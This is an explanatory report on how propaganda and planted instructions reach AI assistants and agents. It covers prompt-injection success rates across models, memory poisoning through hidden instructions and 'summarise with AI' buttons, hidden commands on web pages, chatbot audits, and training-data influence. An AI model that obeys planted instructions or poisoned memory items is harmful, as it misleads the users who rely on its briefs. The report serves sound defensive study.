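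Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic helped build the test and ran the comparison, and its own model did best, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. However, it tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested its rivals through their public services, which may have had some.

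OpenAI's results show how much a model's ranking depends on the attacks used to test it. Among the three GPT-5.6 models in Anthropic's comparison, Sol was the hardest to hijack and Luna the easiest, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures from August, which reverse that order. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injection than Sol.

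Gray Swan now publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it ranks, including Anthropic and Nvidia, though Nvidia's last place does not suggest favouritism.

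Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse in the tracker than closed ones. The foreign ministry may want to run a model on its own computers to keep its questions secret, but the models that allow this are often the easiest to hijack.

Even among one company's models, the ranking changes from test to test. The table shows Anthropic's results with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The last two columns show the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

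| Model | Gray Swan's set, within 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5 on the first test, but attackers succeeded against it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 did worst on the first test but best on the other two. A buyer who wants an agent to read the web would learn more from the browser results than from the headline comparison.

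The browser test also favoured the attacker, because Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the planted text. The results therefore leave out the difficulty of getting the agent to retrieve the page. The coding test was less demanding than its 200 attempts suggest, because the automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already score close to the maximum on the commonly used tests.

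None of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. One safeguard checks incoming text for planted instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A slanted brief involves no dangerous action, so presumably only the first safeguard could stop it.

A larger gap for the study of disinformation is that Gray Swan's scenarios cover thefts, deletions and payments, but not summaries that omit a source. A model trained to resist instructions to delete files might more readily follow one to favour a news site, because many honest users make such requests. The low rate for hidden commands in Chen and colleagues' test is some evidence against this, but that test covered recommendations of products and services, not accounts of a war.

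OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection to go away soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that the company gave this warning after its own testers found a new class of attacks on Atlas, its browser agent.

### How a false item gets into memory

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as the user's preferences, project details or a standing request to cite sources. Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or an unauthorised instruction into those notes.

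Suppose that a week before the convoy decision, the official asks her assistant to summarise an article about the border region. The article contains a hidden instruction to remember a certain news site as the most reliable source on the region. The assistant writes the summary, saves that claim to memory and ends the session. When she later asks about the ceasefire, the software loads the saved claim into the model's input because it is relevant to her question. The claim now looks like something she told the assistant. The assistant gives the site's report of shelling more weight than the monitors' log, even though no page it reads that evening contains a hidden instruction.

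Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a planted instruction can persist in an application's memory after a reset. They gave a GPT-4 chat application a simple way to store notes and exposed it to a planted instruction that made it save part of the attack. After a reset, the application behaved normally, but when the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it retrieved the instruction and followed it again. The instruction only made the application talk like a pirate.

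The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. That would depend on how often the assistant saves the item and later recalls it, and how often the recalled item changes an answer. In the demonstration, the user triggered the second step by asking for the old conversation. Assistants that load relevant memories automatically don't need such a request.

### Links that plant recommendations

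In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already trying to plant items in assistants' memories. Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The most aggressive examples included an entire sales pitch for the assistant to remember.

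Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free software that website owners can install without technical skill. Its makers advertise it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

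This differs from an order hidden in a retrieved page, because the text appears in the box where the user normally types. A model trained to disregard instructions in retrieved pages may still treat it as the user's own request. The user could read the request before or after clicking, but few people check the text behind a summary button.

The 50 requests are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the item. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Microsoft warns that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised", which is possible, but the findings don't show how likely it is.

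Every case involved a real business promoting itself. Microsoft also describes a hypothetical news version, in which an assistant told to prefer one outlet draws its daily summary from that outlet alone. A partisan site could use the same button by changing only the name. Microsoft also notes that many of these sites have comment sections. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable might treat its comments the same way, so a stranger could benefit from a memory that the site's owner planted.

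### Hidden instructions on the public web

Instructions to AI systems embedded in web pages are not always attacks on a reader. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed them, and that owners may only want AI agents to leave their pages alone.

Google searched for such text in Common Crawl, a public web archive. Discarding false alarms was the hardest part, because most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to sort the rest. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search optimisation, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks.

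The malicious texts were mostly crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of pages that try to make an assistant delete every file on the user's computer, an attack Google considered unlikely to work. The texts seemed to come mostly from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, who had not copied the advanced methods in published research. The number of malicious texts found grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this doesn't show that more agents obeyed them.

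None of the categories in SecurityWeek's list is political, and every case Microsoft found was commercial. The searches could have missed political attempts, because Google looked for known patterns and left social media for a separate study, while Microsoft looked only at links that open an AI assistant. Propagandists may also have little reason to use hidden commands, which are easier to filter out than an ordinary false article.

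## What audits find about state propaganda in AI answers

Auditors who tested public chatbots in 2025 and 2026 found false claims in 5% to 35% of answers. Much of that variation comes from the questions they chose and what they counted as a failure. Propaganda can reach an answer through pages the chatbot retrieves or through its training, and the answer rarely shows which.

### NewsGuard's audits in 2025

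NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the most widely quoted figure in March 2025. According to The Decoder, it tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread since April 2022. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, reports that the chatbots repeated the stories as fact about a third of the time. It also reports that chatbots did much better on heavily covered events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

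In August 2025, NewsGuard tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims about current news, not only Russian ones. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of answers, and The Decoder said they were twice as likely to spread false information as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero, as the companies added web search.

These figures also imply that the share of correct answers rose. In August 2024, about 17.5% of answers were false and the chatbots refused to give another 31%, which leaves only about half correct. A year later, about 65% were correct. The chatbots had stopped refusing, so they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones.

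The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 16.67% and ChatGPT at 40%. All of the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered 30 prompts. If so, Copilot's 36.67% and ChatGPT's 40% differ by one answer. Even Claude, which had the lowest rate, was one of six chatbots that repeated an invented quotation in which a Moldovan politician compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep.

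Blocking the Pravda network's sites did not keep its claims out of chatbot answers. Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Sadeghi reports that in a May test, some chatbots no longer cited the network but repeated its stories from other propaganda sites.

NewsGuard sells AI companies fact-checks of false claims, so it benefits commercially if chatbots appear to need them. Its collection of false claims is proprietary, which makes its results hard for outsiders to repeat. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal attempt to repeat them with two of the March prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claims as false. But two prompts are too few to overturn the original result, and the companies had had months to correct those answers.

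### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which describes a test it worked on with NewsGuard. The researchers asked popular chatbots and the largest search engines 30 questions in English. The questions were based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR then checked the responses against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

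The researchers worded some questions as if the false story were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Every chatbot corrected the premise, as did the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results.

On average, the chatbots corrected the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. Not all the remaining answers were false, because an answer could challenge a narrative without fully debunking it. The rate is higher than NewsGuard's figure of about 65% from a year earlier, but the questions had also changed, so it isn't clear how much the chatbots had improved.

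To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative in any way. A search failed if the relevant links on its first page contained only false information. This standard is generous to search engines, since one accurate link was enough to pass even if most users would never click it. The chatbots still failed less often. They mostly cited state media about as often as it appeared in the search links, so avoiding state media doesn't explain their lower failure rate.

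The AI summaries that appear above search results corrected most of the false narratives overall, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed completely more often than ordinary search links did. Google's AI Overview corrected the false narrative most of the time, Microsoft Bing's summaries usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result rests on few answers, because it showed a summary for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions. Google showed one for 27.

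A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The companies are right that a test built from 30 propaganda stories can't show how often ordinary users receive false answers, but it does show what happens when somebody asks about such a story. People are most likely to ask when they have just encountered one.

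The results also go out of date quickly. Google said it had already updated some of the responses, and Bing no longer generates a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Those changes help people who ask the same questions, but they don't show that the products would do better on 30 new stories.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually improve if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. He also described cases in which a chatbot found the only correction of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. An English speaker using ordinary search might never have read that page.

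### Two audits with different questions

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern, found a much lower rate of false answers than NewsGuard. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They took five questions from NewsGuard and wrote five about obscure claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three concerned familiar claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They asked each chatbot every question in English, four times from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers.

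Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those rejected the claim or treated it as unverified, but about ten presented it as one of several "conflicting reports".

Most of the Pravda citations came from one chatbot and most of the false answers from another. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, but its 13.5% rate of false answers works out to 14 of the 21. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda page as support. The false claims in the other 17 may have come from other websites, the model's training or invention, but the study couldn't establish which.

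The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and foreign influence, counted citations instead of false claims. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. For each subject, he used a neutral question, a biased one and one he called malicious, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. On refugees, for instance, the neutral question asked how European states support Ukrainians, and the malicious one asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. ISD asked all 15 questions in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and collected 300 answers.

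About 18% of the answers cited a source linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited such a source, while answers about refugees cited the fewest such sources.

ISD counts an answer that cites a Russian ministry to explain Russia's position the same way as one that repeats the ministry's claims. Its 18% therefore can't be compared with the 5% from Manchester and Bern as if both measured deception.

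| Audit | Questions | Sample | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | Repeating the story as fact | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, some obscure and some familiar | 416 answers in English from four chatbots | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims about current news | Ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
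| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 neutral or slanted questions about the war | 300 answers in five languages from four chatbots | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 false narratives from three states | Popular chatbots, in English | Correcting the narrative | About 75% |

Alyukov and colleagues also used a different question format. They told each chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", whereas NewsGuard's analysts write as ordinary people might, for example as a voter or a worried parent. Asking directly whether Zelenskyy banned Truth Social invites the chatbot to check the claim, unlike a request that takes the ban for granted. This difference alone could explain part of the gap between 5% and 33%. Alyukov and colleagues received no funding for the study and declared no competing interests, so they had less at stake commercially than NewsGuard.

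### Grooming or data voids

The auditors disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian stories. Sadeghi argues that some cases result from direct attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence for this and blame data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages address.

Their main evidence is which questions produced Pravda citations. The three familiar claims produced none in 96 answers, NewsGuard's five questions produced 14 in 160, and the five obscure claims produced 20 in 160. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its pages should have appeared for every type of question. They also point out that the network translates everything its sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject. An operator trying to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on obscure stories.

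This evidence shows when the network's pages appear in an answer, but it can't show why anyone published them. An operator who publishes thousands of pages a day doesn't need to predict which subjects others will neglect, because some pages will fall into data voids anyway. Successful grooming through search would therefore also produce citations on obscure questions and none on familiar ones. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids.

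Sadeghi's own examples also depend on data voids. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. The propagandists had created the void themselves by inventing a person, so almost nothing else online connected the name with fighter aircraft, and several chatbots repeated the story.

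Direct evidence shows that some propagandists want to influence AI. Sadeghi quotes the pro-Kremlin propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a more recent case, reported by The Guardian, in which an Israeli-funded entity posed as an American think tank to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Its website published about 100 reports and more than half a million words in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute found that an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. These statements and payments are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

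Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "grooming". Alyukov and colleagues use it for poisoning a model's training data. NewsGuard wrote in its March 2025 report that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which they get through search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes this passage but refers to training data in its headline.

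An auditor could test whether a model found a story through web search or learned it in training by asking the same questions with search on and off. A model that repeats the story only with search on probably found it on a page, while one that repeats it with search off either learned it or made it up. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary websites, so their results apply to the products as a whole and can't show whether propaganda had entered the training data.

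The best remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is a lack of reliable pages, fact-checkers and news organisations can help by covering neglected stories, and search engines can warn users when results are limited, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend. Blocking sites makes more sense against a persistent operator, although the stories in NewsGuard's tests soon reappeared through other sources.

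### Sanctioned outlets in AI answers

Chatbots cite some Russian sources that are under European Union sanctions. In its 2025 audit, ISD found citations of RT, Sputnik and the Strategic Culture Foundation, which has links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had again found chatbots citing sanctioned Russian sources.

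It is unclear what sanctions law requires of an AI provider in these cases. EU sanctions ban certain Russian state media, and after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Google was asked to restrict search results from such outlets. In October 2025, Maristany de las Casas called on the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a banned outlet. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot also writes its own account of what the cited page contains.

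A simple ban on links would leave other routes open. When ISD's researchers asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT answered the Italian, Spanish and German versions of the question by citing an English-language RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished. It placed the article among verified sources. A filter for RT's web address would have missed it. Grok cited posts on X by RT journalists and by influencers who often amplify RT's content. A chatbot might also repeat a banned outlet's claim without citing anyone, and an outside auditor would then have little chance of tracing it.

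ISD recommends that companies block Russian state sources or label them clearly. Its researcher told WIRED that users should learn why a source is under sanctions, according to ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda*. Labelling would suit a historian or diplomat who needs to know what the Russian government claims, but it wouldn't help a provider if the Commission decided that the law forbids distributing the material even with a label.

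A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, imposes stricter duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was close to that number in October 2025. ISD wanted AI companies to assess the risks in advance, but the threshold concerns general oversight and leaves the question about sanctions open.

### State media in training data

Language models learn much of what they know from large collections of web pages, and those collections contain state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a public collection for training language models, and found 118 million articles from state media outlets. That count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets that governments control.

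In the English part of the collection, outlets under government control supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages over the same period, so the controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%. The sharp change after 2024 happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the software that collects pages for training, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open to it. The figures also depend on which outlets are labeled as controlled. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the American government's broadcaster as controlled. With 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

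State media make up much more of the material in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages. Developers who need Uyghur text have few other sources.

An article can be in a training collection without changing a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested whether Chinese state media does change them. They first compared a public training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

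They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from this material. The models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. Next, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on state-coordinated articles. After further training on as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons with Chinese prompts. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

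This experiment is the strongest evidence that state media can change a model through training. But the researchers trained the model on a concentrated set of articles after its main training had ended, and the same articles might have less influence when a developer mixes them with trillions of other words. The researchers also measured how favourable answers were to the government rather than whether they were true, and a model can praise a leader without stating anything false.

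### The language of the question

Waight and colleagues also compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the researchers found that models' answers about a government tended to be more favourable in its country's own language than in English if the media there had little freedom. The difference was small where the media were free.

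The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated them on current ones. On his personal site, solomonmg, he reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tilt across 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same cross-country pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the pattern isn't limited to models from countries that control their media.

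The correlation is strong, but it could have other causes. The measure uses English answers as the baseline, so a gap could partly reflect unusually critical English-language coverage of an authoritarian government. Polite conventions for writing about leaders may also differ between languages. The China experiments make an effect of state media plausible, but nobody has repeated them for all 38 countries. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the political balance of three models' answers changed with the language, but it doesn't trace the change to particular training texts.

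The language of a question can also determine what a system retrieves. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For example, they asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, and gave the models different collections of state media to read. When a model read only state media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, the language governments use to address foreign readers.

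Giving a model the state media of every claimant made its answers more consistent across languages but lowered their accuracy, which the researchers measured as agreement with Wikipedia. Unsurprisingly, models scored higher on that measure when they read Wikipedia instead. The four models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may handle rival claims differently.

The audits of public chatbots gave mixed results on whether answers vary by language. ISD found little difference, with Russian state sources in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in French and German. NewsGuard tested seven languages and found that chatbots did worst in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi also describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. The Nordic countries have a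 free press, so their results might instead be due to a shortage of pages in their languages. ISD's audit was unlikely to detect the effect of such a shortage because its five languages have plenty of reliable coverage of the war.

### Local models and filtered training data

Some countries have responded by adapting models to their own languages. In *Friend or Foe?* (June 2026), Kamińska and Klynina tested whether a model built for Ukrainians would resist Russian propaganda. They compared four open models that share the same base: Google's Gemma 3, two models adapted for Ukrainian (Lapa and MamayLM), and one adapted for Russian (Saiga).

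One audit tested models on ten Russian narratives, including the claims that Ukraine needs "denazification" and that Ukrainians and Russians are one people. For each narrative, the models divided 100% between the internationally accepted position and the Russian one. The prompts were in English, Ukrainian and Russian, phrased once as a formal analysis and once as a casual question. The models had no safety instructions and no web search, so their answers reflect their training.

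When the researchers asked for a formal analysis in Russian, Lapa gave the accepted position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% from Gemma and 78% from Saiga. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi government, Lapa gave the accepted position 30%, while Saiga gave it 95% and labelled the Russian arguments propaganda.

Kamińska and Klynina call this a paradox, but the other Ukrainian model, MamayLM, averaged 77.5% on the same questions, almost the same as Saiga. The results show that a model's national label doesn't guarantee how it will answer, but they don't show that adapting a model to Ukrainian makes it weaker. The wording of the request could also matter as much as the choice of model. On the "one people" question, Gemma gave the accepted position 35% in the formal version and 75% in the casual one, even though its formal analysis had concluded that the evidence for that position was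 stronger.

The researchers suggest that Saiga's Russian training material may have included journalism and scholarship that refute these narratives, while Lapa's may have consisted mostly of literature and everyday Ukrainian. They did not examine the training data, so this is a guess. Developers who try to keep propaganda out of training by filtering out a subject also remove the refutations.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages. The developers first removed web domains linked to propaganda, using blocking lists such as the one from Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort the documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.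 This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The topic filter catches copies on other sites that a blocking list misses, but it is less precise and also discards honest reporting. For example, an independent Russian journalist's account of Bucha would probably fall into the same group as a state outlet's denial. Bergmanis and colleagues compared the base model on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading, reasoning and general knowledge, so good scores don't show whether the filter made its answers about the war more accurate. Filtering also has no effect on retrieval, so a search agent built on TildeOpen could still find and read the deleted articles on the web.

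### How far the results apply to agents

In the chatbot audits, an auditor grades the final answer to a person's question. The agent preparing the ceasefire brief writes its own questions, and nobody grades the intermediate answers it collects.

Most of the audit questions also named the false story, which makes both the propaganda and any fact-check of it easy to find. The official asks only whether the ceasefire is holding, so her question gives the agent no hint that anyone disputes the shelling of a particular village. ISD's neutral questions are closer to hers, and 11% of the answers to them cited a Russian state source. A long report may be much more likely than a single answer to include such a source. If a brief drew on ten such answers and each had an independent 11% chance of citing a state source, the chance of at least one citation would be about 69%. Real searches overlap, so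 the chances would not be independent, and citing a source doesn't mean accepting its claims.

The audits are also easier than some of the work agents do because they test older claims. NewsGuard had already fact-checked the narratives in NPR's test, but an agent may have to assess a report of shelling that supposedly happened last night, before anyone has published a fact-check. A chatbot that corrects three-quarters of established falsehoods may correct far fewer in the first hours after a story breaks. To measure this, an audit would have to follow new stories from the day they appear.

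Answers that passed an audit could also cause problems in a brief. About ten answers described "conflicting reports", and Alyukov and colleagues did not count them as supporting the false claim. But an unfounded suggestion that reports conflict might be enough to delay the convoy.

Finally, an audit may not test the product an organisation uses. Alyukov and colleagues tested the chatbots' public websites, not the versions that developers connect to their own software. A ministry that builds an agent on the same model might give it different instructions and a different search tool. Chen and colleagues found that changing the surrounding software can raise or lower the rate at which the same model is misled. The ministry would learn more by running the auditors' questions, and new ones about its own region, through the agent it intends to use.

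## How false claims are repeated and passed between agents

A false claim can look better supported each time somebody repeats it, even if nobody adds any evidence. An agent may find ten sites that all copied one anonymous post, or an answer that another AI system wrote after reading the post, and mistake the repetition for confirmation. The same can happen when several agents share a task and one passes the claim to the next without saying where it came from.

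### Counting copies as evidence

Suppose that, before the agent searches, the odds that shells hit the border village last night are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. The agent then finds a page reporting an attack. Such a page is three times as likely to appear if the attack happened as if it didn't, so it favours the claim by 3 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, each independent page multiplies the odds by this ratio:

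odds after n independent pages = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

| Independent pages | Odds | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99 | 99.8% |

Now suppose that nine of the ten pages are copies of the first, and that their publishers would have copied it whether or not it was true. The copies add no evidence, so the probability that the claim is true is still 2.9%, the same as with one page. An agent that counted every page as independent evidence would be almost certain of a claim that is probably false.

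In practice, repetition often falls between these extremes. Suppose the nine other publishers each make a quick check of their own, and repeat the report 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the report is true by only 1.125. Together, the nine raise the probability from 2.9% to about 8%, about as much as one more independent page would.

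To avoid this error, an agent has to work out who copied whom. Matching wording is an unreliable clue because honest newspapers often print the same agency report word for word, and a propagandist can have a language model rewrite one story ten times.

### Whether agents make the error

Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash discounted exact copies of a page but treated differently worded pages from one attacker as independent sources. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on false pages that supported each other in more elaborate ways. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, covers 154 invented consumer brands and places five false pages per brand among 72,039 genuine pages.

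Bi and colleagues kept the number of false pages the same but changed how convincing the pages looked. At the first level, sources such as personal posts simply praised the brand. At the second, the same claim appeared in a plausible guide or ranking alongside some accurate information. At the third, several kinds of page seemed to confirm it with ratings, certificates, test reports and customer reviews.

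Each model answered 120 questions at each level. Another model scored from 0 to 2 how well the agent recognised evidence that was unreliable or only appeared independent. When agents received no warning, the average score fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. The table shows how often the final answer favoured an invented brand that the agent had seen on a false page. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

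| Answers favouring an invented brand | Bare claim | Plausible guide | Apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Average of ten models | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Average, with a warning | 28.6% | 36.2% | 38.8% |

The recognition score fell by two-thirds, but the share of answers favouring an invented brand rose by less than eight percentage points. The two measures may have moved so differently because an agent can prefer a well-known brand without noticing anything wrong with the evidence for the invented one. Judging from the percentages, each model's figures seem to come from only about 60 runs, so differences of a few points may be chance.

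The third level added more authoritative kinds of page as well as apparent agreement, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Early versions give some evidence about copying. When Bi and colleagues repeated a claim in the same words, the models detected the coordination more easily. When they put all the supporting evidence on one page, an agent could dismiss it all by rejecting that page.

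The warning told agents to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to watch for false corroboration. It raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for independent confirmation and read new evidence from a genuine page, from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at all three levels, so convincing pages didn't succeed by making agents check less. Bi and colleagues suggest that checking changed the agents' conclusions less often at the third level, but there is little direct evidence for this. Among warned agents that had first accepted a brand and then checked it, nine of 11 dropped it at the first level and two of three at the third.

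In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, open-source agents adopted the planted conclusion only slightly more often with five false documents than with one. Differences in design may explain much of the apparent conflict with Bi and colleagues' results. Zhu and colleagues varied only the number of documents, while Bi and colleagues varied only their presentation. Even a single document in Zhu and colleagues' test was a paper from a prestigious institution, so it started with credibility that Bi and colleagues added only at the later levels.

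The two studies' results are also closer than they first appear. HAE-GEO's largest effect was on recognising suspicious evidence, which Zhu and colleagues didn't measure in finished reports. Better presentation raised the rate at which final answers endorsed the falsehood by about eight points in the HAE-GEO study, while extra documents raised it by at most six in Zhu and colleagues' study.

The small effect of extra documents doesn't show that agents recognised them as repetition. In the worked example, one page justifies a probability of only 2.9%. An agent that accepts a conclusion after reading one document has already given that document far too much weight, so further documents can add less. But Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion twice as often with three documents as with one.

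### AI answers that become sources

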